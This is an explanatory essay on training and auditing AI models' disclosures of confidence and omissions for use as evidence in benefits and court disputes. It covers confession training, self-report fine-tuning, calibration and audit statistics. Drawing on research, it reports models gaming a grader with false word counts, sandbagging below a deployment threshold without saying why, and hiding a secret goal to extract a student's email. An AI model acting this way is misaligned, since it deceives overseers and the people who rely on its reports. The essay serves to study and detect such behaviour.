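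This happens because reinforcement learning adjusts a model only through the outputs it produces, and each output's effect is proportional to how often it appears. Suppose a model usually gets a question wrong but states 95 percent confidence in 99 of 100 attempts and 20 percent in the other. The low figure earns a much better reward, but it is so rare that the model may keep stating 95 percent for a long time.

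Wang and colleagues addressed this by first showing the model examples that used the whole range of confidence values. They had the model answer each training question 50 times, then set the target confidence for each response halfway between the overall success rate and that response's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 responses were right, the right ones got a target of 70 percent and the wrong ones 20 percent. The average across all 50 is still 40 percent, the true success rate. They used equal numbers of examples for each target value and trained the model to imitate the reasoning only in the right responses.

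When they then applied the Brier reward, the calibration error on mathematics was 0.086, compared with 0.145 without the extra stage. On eight collections of general questions, it fell from 0.312 to 0.182, a large improvement that still left the stated confidence about 18 percentage points off on average.

### How confession training works

Confidence training covers one line of the payslip disclosure. For the lines about what the model left undone, the closest method is the confession, a second output in which a model reports how its first one fell short. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way:

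1. The model answers a request, and a grader scores the answer for correctness, style, safety and so on.
2. A system message asks the model for a report on that answer.
3. The model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and adds any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls.
4. A separate grader scores only the report, and only for honesty. Nothing in the report changes the score for the answer.

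Because of the last step, the model can cheat on the task, keep the reward and get more for admitting it. In one test, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the counts were wrong, and a grader that was bad at counting often accepted them. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement. As training continued, the grader caught fewer of the bad letters, but the share that the model confessed to rose to nearly 100 percent.

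A model could also try to fool the grader that scores its confession. Barak, Wu and colleagues argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026) that honesty will usually be easier. In their example, an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10 percent chance of passing and a trick has a 50 percent chance, so the model earns more reward on the task by using the trick. A false confession might also succeed half the time, but the model can instead admit the trick and point to the line of code that proves it. If the grader accepts that admission more than half the time, the model earns more reward for its confession by being honest.

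This reasoning works best when an admission is easy to verify. If a model admits "I did not open page 212", the grader can check the log. The reasoning is much weaker for an admission like "I gave the employer's account too much weight", which the grader may have no way to confirm.

In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess an average of 4.4 percent of the time. OpenAI appears to mean 4.4 percent of all answers, not only of the bad ones. If so, a model with that rate that broke an instruction in 20 percent of its answers would have failed to confess 22 percent of its violations. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and used relatively little data and computing power.

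In January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training made the model more likely to identify its bad behaviour and count it as a failure, but changed little when the model had behaved well. Confessions appeared to get worse in one test, which concerned sandbagging (performing badly on purpose). The model had read that its developer would not deploy it if it scored above 50 percent. After training, it often admitted giving wrong answers but did not explain that it was trying to stay below the threshold. A court could similarly learn from a model's disclosure that it had left out a medical report, but not that an instruction to favour refusals had led it to do so.

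Most of the missing confessions had a simpler cause, either ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model had not noticed. If a model reads £340 on a payslip as £840, it will probably report that it read the payslip correctly. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer honestly about the matters on its list but omit a problem nobody thought to ask about. In the payslip case, a confession could supply the lines about illegible documents and unchecked steps, but a tester still has to measure the misreading rate.

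The deployer also has to keep the two rewards separate after release. If it discards every answer with a damaging confession and trains the next version on the rest, the new model could learn to leave faults out of its confessions, because admitting a fault would make an answer less likely to be kept for training.

### Self-report fine-tuning and Sam Marks's objections

Self-report fine-tuning is simpler because it uses only example conversations. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. In all 770 examples, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. They trained GPT-4.1 on both the answers and the replies, so it learned to make mistakes as well as admit them.

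The tests were very different from the training. In one, the model worked as a tutor with secret instructions to obtain the student's email address and not to reveal this aim. When the researchers asked directly whether it had a hidden goal, the original model always denied having one. The trained model's F1 score, which combines the share of hidden goals it admitted with the share of its admissions that were correct, was 0.98 out of a possible 1. It falsely admitted to a hidden goal in at most 1 percent of the conversations without one. Further questions recovered between 28 and 100 percent of the goal's details, depending on the task.

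A benefits agency might give a model hidden instructions to look for grounds to refuse claims. A model trained to disclose accurately might reveal those instructions when a claimant asks. But Li and colleagues found that such an admission only shows what the model was told to do, and doesn't show whether it succeeded. The system instructions in the log would be better evidence. A product also shouldn't give wrong answers half the time so that it can practise admitting them.

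Sam Marks, whose group at Anthropic has run similar experiments, doubts that all these gains come from greater honesty. He points to a variant of the experiment by Li and colleagues that taught the model the honest replies but not the wrong answers. This training had almost no effect, probably because the model already answered such follow-up questions honestly. He thinks such training works only if it includes situations where the model would otherwise lie. Training that included them raised the average honesty rate from 27 to 52 percent in his group's tests, which used situations unlike those in the training. His group also tried giving the model a separate section for honest statements, but this worked no better than making its ordinary answers more honest.

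Marks makes a related objection to the confession results. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without special training, so the training may have made it more thorough rather than more honest. Gabriel Wu, one of the researchers on that project, agrees that this may partly explain the results. But he replies that in the letter experiment, a model admitted to a trick it had learned during the same training. The team also examined failed confessions from before and after training and found no deliberate omissions.

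A more complete list of unread documents is useful to the claimant with the payslips even if the model has only become more thorough. The cause of the improvement matters when the model has a reason to conceal a fault, such as an instruction to protect the agency's decision. A model that is merely thorough might then write a long disclosure that leaves out the one important item.

### Vague answers and hedges written for the grader

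Damani and colleagues marked an answer right only if it matched the expected one, which left little room for vagueness. A disclosure has no single expected wording, and a vague one is more likely to be true. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of calculating an overpayment to the penny. If it gives its figure and reports 30 percent confidence, it scores 0.3², or 0.09, on average. If the grader also accepts "The claimant was probably overpaid", which has a 95 percent chance of being right, the model can average 0.95², or about 0.90, with a sentence that doesn't help the tribunal.

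The training program can prevent this by requiring the model to give an amount, or a range with a penalty for its width. A standard penalty for a 90 percent range is its width plus 20 times the distance by which the true amount falls outside it. If the true overpayment is £1,250, the penalty is 210 for a range of £1,090 to £1,300 and 1,500 for a range of £500 to £2,000. If the true overpayment is £1,320, the penalty for the narrow range is 210 + 20 × 20, or 610. The model does best by giving a range as narrow as the evidence allows.

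Graders can also reward caveats for sounding cautious. A model could then learn to add caveats whether or not they are true, much as the letter-writing model learned to add false word counts.

Wu has noted that the model grading OpenAI's confessions tended to score longer ones higher. Length is a poor goal for a disclosure, so the grader should compare each statement with the log and penalise false admissions as well as omissions. For example, "Some payslips were hard to read" is a false admission if the model being graded read all 26 without difficulty.

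Good calibration may also fail to carry over to legal work. None of the experiments above trained or tested confidence on court files, leases or benefit decisions. The closest evidence comes from tests on unfamiliar questions, where calibration errors of 0.18 to 0.21 remained after the best training. In earlier tests of legal citation, models were highly confident in provisions of Saudi law that they had invented, even though the same models did well on European law. A developer who trains a model on quiz questions therefore cannot assume that its "90 percent" answers will be right as often when it reads a tenancy agreement.

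### A training set for disclosures, and the labels it needs

A training set for this purpose would contain realistic files, the model's own answers about them, and a label for each statement that the disclosure should include. The table outlines one for a benefits agency.

| Statement to train | How to create the example | Source of the label | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which pages the model could not read | Blur or remove pages from a complete file | The original file | Low |
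| Which steps it did not check | Let the model work with its usual tools | The log | Low |
| What was supplied, retrieved or inferred | Put known facts in the prompt and the documents | A comparison of texts, with people checking paraphrases | Medium |
| How likely an amount is to be right | Ask the same question 50 times | Amounts that two people have checked | Medium |
| Whether one document changed the answer | Run the summary many times with and without it | The difference between the two sets of runs | High |
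| Whether a summary left out something important | Use past case files | Several specialists working separately | High |
| How likely a legal conclusion is to be right | Use past disputes | Final decisions, where they exist | High |

About half the files should have nothing wrong with them, so the model also learns when to leave out a warning. If Marks is right, the set also needs situations that tempt the model to misreport, such as a hidden instruction to make the agency's case look strong or a user who asks for a printout without caveats. The confidence examples should cover the full range of values, as in the work of Wang and colleagues. The grader should score the disclosure separately from the answer.

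Developers can produce some labels without an expert. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose training models to be consistent across related outputs, including between a model's description of its behaviour and the behaviour itself. A developer could submit the same lease twice, once as if from the tenant and once as if from the landlord, and reward the model for reporting the same illegible clauses both times. But the model could be consistent and still inaccurate if it missed the same clause in both versions.

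Measuring a document's influence on an answer takes many runs because answers vary by chance. Suppose a summary mentions nerve damage in 70 percent of runs with page 212 and 60 percent without it. With 50 runs of each version, the margin of error on that difference is about 19 points, so the developer could not tell whether the page had any effect. Labeling this one example with reasonable certainty would take several hundred runs.

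Important omissions are hard to label because two doctors may disagree about whether an old test result belongs in a summary, and the answer can depend on a legal issue that nobody has raised yet. The developer should keep both judgments rather than force a single label, since the disagreement is a reason for the model to mention the result. Real files also contain medical and financial details that an agency may not be free to share with a developer.

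Wrong labels also distort confidence. If a model reads 90 percent of payslips correctly but the marking program rejects 5 percent of the correct readings, the measured success rate is 85.5 percent. The reward will then train the model to state about 86 percent confidence, and the model will look well calibrated to anyone who uses the same marking program.

A model trained only on past disputes would understate its reliability, because disputed answers are wrong unusually often. In the earlier example of a benefits agency, it would learn to state about a 49 percent chance of being right for answers that are right 95 percent of the time. Past disputes are the most tempting source of labels because a tribunal has already decided who was right, but the agency would also need to pay people to check a random sample of the decisions that nobody challenged.

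## Auditing the disclosures

Because a developer's labels can be wrong, an auditor has to check the finished product on cases whose answers the auditor has established separately. Suppose a benefits agency uses a product that reads payslips, calculates overpayments and attaches a disclosure like the one for the claimant with 26 payslips. The audit has five steps. The auditor defines the task and the cases, builds a test set with known answers, measures errors and calibration, compares the disclosures with the logs, and repeats the work after every change.

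### Defining the task and the cases

The auditor needs a task narrow enough to test, such as "reads take-home pay, to the penny, from payslips that claimants photograph with their phones" rather than "reads financial documents". The auditor also has to state which employers, layouts and kinds of photograph the test covers, so that a judge can tell whether it applies to a disputed payslip.

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examined five audits of STRmix, a program that analyses DNA mixtures from several people. An American standard from 2020 instructs laboratories to test samples like those they intend to analyse, but does not require them to specify the range of those samples. None of the five audit reports specified this range, yet all five could count as compliant on a lenient reading of the standard.

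STRmix also needs an analyst to estimate how many people contributed to a sample. Two of the audits gave the program the true number. In another, the analysts made their own estimates, which were too low for 25 of the 40 five-person mixtures, and the program then missed some true contributors. An audit of the payslip product should likewise reflect ordinary use, with claimants' real photographs and officials' own wording rather than clean scans and an expert's prompt.

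The auditor should take the correct answers from employers' payroll records, because a person reading a blurred payslip can make the same mistake as the model. The auditor needs one random sample of all files and another of disputed files, and should report the error rate for each. The developer should not see either sample in advance, because it could then train the model on the answers.

### How many cases are enough

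Suppose the product reads 59 payslips without a mistake. If its true error rate were 5 percent, the chance of such a clean run would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 percent. The auditor can therefore claim, at 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is below 5 percent. In general, *n* cases without a mistake support an error rate below *p* if

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For a rate below 1 percent, the smallest *n* that works is 299. The 95 percent means that a product with an error rate of 5 percent or more would pass the test less than one time in 20. It does not mean that this product has a 95 percent chance of being good.

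With a single mistake among the 59 cases, the results would no longer support the claim. The measured error rate would be only 1.7 percent, but the upper limit would rise to 7.8 percent. The table shows how many cases the auditor needs if the product makes a few mistakes.

| Mistakes | Cases needed to claim a rate below 5% | Cases needed to claim a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
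| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 4 | 181 | 913 |

The auditor has to choose a row before starting. If she plans to test 59 payslips but extends the sample to 93 when she finds one mistake, the probability that a product with a 5 percent error rate passes rises from 4.8 to 7.5 percent. A company could also test the same product on several fresh sets of 59 and report only a set with no mistakes. After fourteen sets, it would have an even chance of having found at least one.

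Good products also often fail small tests. A product that misreads 1 percent of payslips has a 45 percent chance of failing a 59-case test that allows no mistakes. With 181 cases and up to four mistakes allowed, it has a 96 percent chance of passing, and a pass is equally strong evidence that its error rate is below 5 percent.

All these figures assume independent cases. Suppose 60 payslips come from six employers, and the product reads either all or none of an employer's payslips correctly. The auditor then has only six independent cases, and a perfect score on six supports an error rate below 39 percent. Usually the overlap is partial. If the *n* cases come in groups of *m*, a common approximation for the number of independent cases is

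*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* measures how closely results within a group agree, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. With 300 payslips in groups of ten and a *ρ* of 0.2, the auditor has about 107 independent cases. A perfect score then supports a rate below 2.8 percent, not 1 percent. Running one payslip 59 times still gives only one case.

### Calibration and the logs

Calibration figures need intervals too. In the earlier invented test of a model on investment returns, 78 of the 100 answers given with 90 percent confidence were right. The 95 percent interval for that share runs from about 69 to 85 percent, so the model was clearly overconfident. Of the 40 answers given with 50 percent confidence, 24 were right, but the interval runs from 45 to 74 percent, so the apparent underconfidence could be luck. A deployer that displayed 60 percent instead of 50 might be correcting an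 error that doesn't exist.

Even a perfectly calibrated model will show gaps between its stated confidence and its accuracy in a small test. If it gives 20 answers with 70 percent confidence, the share that are right will differ from 70 percent by about 8 points on average. Measuring the accuracy of a group at 90 percent confidence to within 5 points takes about 140 answers. The auditor should therefore report how many answers each group contained.

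The auditor takes a random sample of disclosures and compares every statement in their factual lines with the log. She should count false statements, such as "I read each payslip once" when the log shows that the product never opened two of them. She should also count omissions, such as a failed search that the disclosure leaves out. One faulty log entry can affect several lines, so the eight lines of a disclosure are not independent cases.

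The log may be incomplete. To check, the auditor can use the product through an ordinary account, record the screen, and later ask the deployer for the logs of those sessions. If a session is missing, the log has a gap that a hash chain cannot show. Using an ordinary account also makes it harder for the deployer to give the auditor better service than it gives claimants.

### Whether the disclosure adds information

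A disclosure can be accurate and still tell the reader nothing about the answer it accompanies. Four tests can detect this.

The auditor removes one payslip from a complete set of 26 and runs the calculation again. The disclosure should list 25 payslips and give the date of the missing one. If it still lists 26, the model is not basing the list on the documents.

The auditor can plant an error by altering one payslip so that its amount no longer fits the running total on the next one. A careful reader could notice the conflict, so the stated confidence should fall. If she changed every related figure to match, nothing in the file would reveal the alteration, and unchanged confidence would not be a fault. Suppose she alters 50 files and the confidence changes in 40. If rises and falls were equally likely, it would fall in 30 or more of the 40 only about 0.1 percent of the time. The size of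 the fall also matters. If the product gets only 60 percent of the altered files right, a drop in confidence from 97 to 95 percent is far too small.

The auditor submits the same file with the request reworded each time, writing as the claimant, as the agency, and as a user who asks for no caveats. The model's tone may change, but it should list the same illegible payslips every time.

An auditor can compare a model's disclosure with boilerplate, such as the court-ordered warning described in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026). In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, although its maker kept the method secret. The court required a written warning about the secrecy and the lack of a completed validation study on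 Wisconsin's population. The warning was useful, but it was the same in every defendant's report.

The auditor can measure whether a confidence figure does better than a fixed statement. If *B* is the model's Brier score and *B*₀ is the score for always stating the average accuracy, then

skill = 1 − *B* / *B*₀

A positive skill means the individual figures add information. In the investment test, the model scored 0.206 and a constant 72 percent scored 0.202, so the skill was −0.02. The skill rises to about +0.02 after the deployer converts the figures to match the measured accuracy.

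Those figures are more useful for choosing which answers to check first than one would expect from the score. The 200 answers contained 56 mistakes. An official who checks 50 answers at random will find about 14 of the mistakes, while one who checks the 50 least confident answers will find about 19.

To test the rest of the disclosure, the auditor can give one group of officials each answer with its own disclosure, give another group the same answers with boilerplate, and count the mistakes each group finds in an hour. This comparison has the same purpose as the question about AI agents in general in the experiments on self-knowledge. If both groups find the same number of mistakes, the disclosure has not helped officials find them.

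### Letting the opponent choose the cases

An auditor who works for the agency may not think of the cases that matter most to a claimant. Abebe, Hardt and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022) that criminal defendants choose some of the tests. They imagine a DNA program that is right for 99 percent of mixtures and always wrong for the other 1 percent. A defendant whose sample belongs to that 1 percent would get a wrong result despite the program's high average accuracy.

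In their method, the defence chooses a family *F* of case types that resemble the defendant's, and a check with a pass mark. A tool *A* passes only if

check(*A*, *Q*) = Pass for every case type *Q* in *F*

For a DNA sample, one type might be mixtures from two people with a similar amount of DNA, and another might be mixtures analysed on the same manufacturer's equipment. Good results on one type cannot make up for bad results on another. If there are too few test cases to judge a type with confidence, the tool fails, so the party that relies on the tool bears the burden of missing evidence.

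The claimant might choose photographs taken in poor light, payslips with handwritten corrections, and payslips in her own employer's layout. The auditor then needs enough payslips of each kind. A product with a 1 percent error rate in all three groups has a 17 percent chance of reading 59 payslips from each without a mistake. If the auditor tests 181 from each and allows up to four mistakes per group, the product has an 89 percent chance of passing.

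An opponent could abuse this power by choosing only known failures. Abebe and colleagues point out that a court can exclude irrelevant tests, but concede that their method does not resolve disputes over which tests to choose. One safeguard is to have both sides name their groups before anyone sees a result, and to report the results for every group.

### What the DNA cases decided about access

Testing requires access, and courts have argued for years about access to DNA software. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, considered a murder case that relied partly on TrueAllele, a competitor of STRmix. Ordinary methods could not interpret the DNA on a revolver, but TrueAllele linked the DNA to Pickett. His lawyers asked for the program's source code, the instructions its programmers wrote.

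The maker, Cybergenetics, offered an inspection under video surveillance that allowed only handwritten notes and carried an automatic fine of $1 million for a breach. The court found that Pickett was entitled to the code, bug reports and change logs under a protective order, which limits who can see the material and how they can use it. It reasoned that trade secret law exists to stop competitors from taking confidential information, not to hide relevant evidence from a defendant. To get access, a defendant had to show a particular need, and the judge would consider the supporting expert evidence, how specific the request was and how to protect the company.

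Cybergenetics relied on 36 validation studies. Seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and the company's co-founder had written or co-written six of those. The court was also influenced by the example of FST, a DNA program that New York City had used in thousands of prosecutions. A review of the code found that FST left some DNA locations out of its calculation without notifying the user, which FST's validation studies had not revealed.

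The prosecution replied, fairly, that testing had exposed the errors in STRmix before anyone read its code. Most courts have also refused access. Cen and colleagues found 24 disputes over TrueAllele's source code, and the defence lost 21, under *Frye*, *Daubert* and other tests alike. *Pickett* arose under *Frye*, which New Jersey's criminal courts have since replaced with an approach closer to *Daubert*, according to Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey Supreme Court Orders Plenary Hearing Before Special Adjudicator*. The decision is therefore a useful precedent for access, but not the usual result.

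For a language model, being able to run tests matters more than seeing the code, because reading the model's parameters would not reveal how often it misreads a payslip. But reading the code of the software around the model could reveal an error like the one in FST, such as cutting off a 600-page medical file at page 500 without warning.

### Who should test, and what they need

The deployer should run the first audit because it has the logs and can fix what it finds. But an audit by the deployer is weak evidence in a dispute, and under the note to draft Rule 707, judges would ask about independent evaluation. An outside tester needs the following access.

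| Access | What it lets the tester check | Protection for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of queries to the same version, with the same settings | Error rate, calibration and the effect of changed documents | An account that closes after the audit |
| Hidden instructions | Whether they favour one side or suppress caveats | A protective order |
| Logs of past answers | Whether disclosures match what happened | Removal of names and other personal details |
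| Code around the model | Whether it drops pages or alters figures | Inspection on a computer the company supplies |

A tester who works on the company's computer should keep a separate copy of the results. In the *New York Times*'s copyright case, OpenAI gave newspapers two virtual machines for searching its training data. After more than 150 hours of work, the newspapers lost the programs and search results they had stored on one machine, and each side blamed the other.

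Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another, and propose a three-step test for judges. The judge first asks whether the other side's access would provide evidence that the requesting party lacks. Next, the judge compares the benefit and risk of the request with those of the minimum access needed to reproduce the alleged harm. Finally, the company can offer a substitute if it lets the requesting party prove the same thing. Judges will struggle to put figures on benefit and risk, but the final step is practical. A claimant who asks for the model's parameters could accept 2,000 queries instead, because they would measure the error rate better. A general description of how language models work would not be a fair substitute.

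Sometimes a company refuses any useful access. In a Houston case that Cen and colleagues describe, a software company would not reveal its formula for rating teachers, even to the school district that used the ratings to dismiss teachers. The court let the company keep its trade secret and reasoned that the remedy was to overturn the policy. Evidence law could also let companies keep their secrets, but a party that cannot let its opponent test the output should not be able to rely on it.

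Contracts can prevent testing even without a trade secret claim. Abebe and colleagues note that some makers of forensic software refuse research licences to academics while telling judges that their products have passed peer review. A chatbot's terms of service could have a similar effect by banning automated queries, since an audit that runs several hundred cases repeatedly may need thousands of queries. *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* (2024) argues that defence experts and academics should presumptively receive a licence for any software the government uses to produce evidence of guilt. It would also require disclosure of all earlier runs on the same sample, which would reveal whether a party had kept only the most helpful one. An agency has the most leverage to demand such terms before it buys the product.

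Access alone does little for a tenant who cannot pay someone to label 299 cases. Abebe and colleagues suggest that researchers publish ready-made affidavits on known weaknesses, along with test tools that lawyers can adapt. They also recommend that public defenders' offices employ technical staff, as the Legal Aid Society in New York does. Neutral regulators are useful, but they have no duty to look for the flaw that would help a particular defendant.

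### Testing again after a change

In *Pickett*, the advocacy group Upturn pointed out that the version of TrueAllele used in the case was newer than every validation study the prosecution cited. When the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office audited version 2.6.2 of STRmix, it relied partly on its earlier audit of version 2.4 to estimate how much results vary between runs.

For the payslip product, a new hidden instruction, temperature setting or program for reading photographs should trigger a new audit, just as a new model should. Until that audit is complete, the disclosure should state that the error rate comes from the earlier version of the product.

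The auditor should run the old and new versions on the same cases and look at every answer that changed. Each version might make six mistakes in 300 cases, but if all six of the new version's mistakes involve handwritten corrections, the product has become worse for some claimants. She also needs fresh cases to measure the new error rate, because the developer may have used the old mistakes to improve the model. A deployer that rents its model from another company can run a small fixed set of cases every day to detect unannounced changes.

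### Signs of a failed audit

The STRmix reports contain many of the warning signs that a lawyer should look for in an audit of a language model.

- **The disclosure never varies.** It is the same for a clear file and a damaged one, or almost every answer carries the same confidence.
- **The report has no pass mark.** The Maryland State Police found that STRmix missed true contributors up to 16 percent of the time, and concluded that it had performed "as expected".
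- **Nobody explains the sample size.** Maryland used 17 five-person mixtures and New York used 40. If each mixture counts as one case, even a perfect result on 17 supports only an error rate below 16 percent.
- **Mistakes stop counting as mistakes.** One New York report described false matches as "not a failure of STRmix".
- **The report assumes that people will catch the errors.** Another New York report expected trained analysts to notice odd results, but did not test whether they would.
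- **The seller did the work.** Several reports contained signs that STRmix's developers had carried out some or all of the audit.
- **The errors lead to no limits on use.** None of the five audits used the program's mistakes to rule out any type of sample.

A judge can easily miss these signs if the report cites a recognised standard. In *United States v. Anderson*, the court counted compliance with the DNA standard in favour of admitting the evidence. Specific limits are more useful to a judge. Jin and colleagues cite two federal cases, *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, in which judges excluded DNA results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratories had validated. If the agency's audit covered only printed payslips, a tribunal could similarly refuse to rely on the product's reading of a handwritten one.
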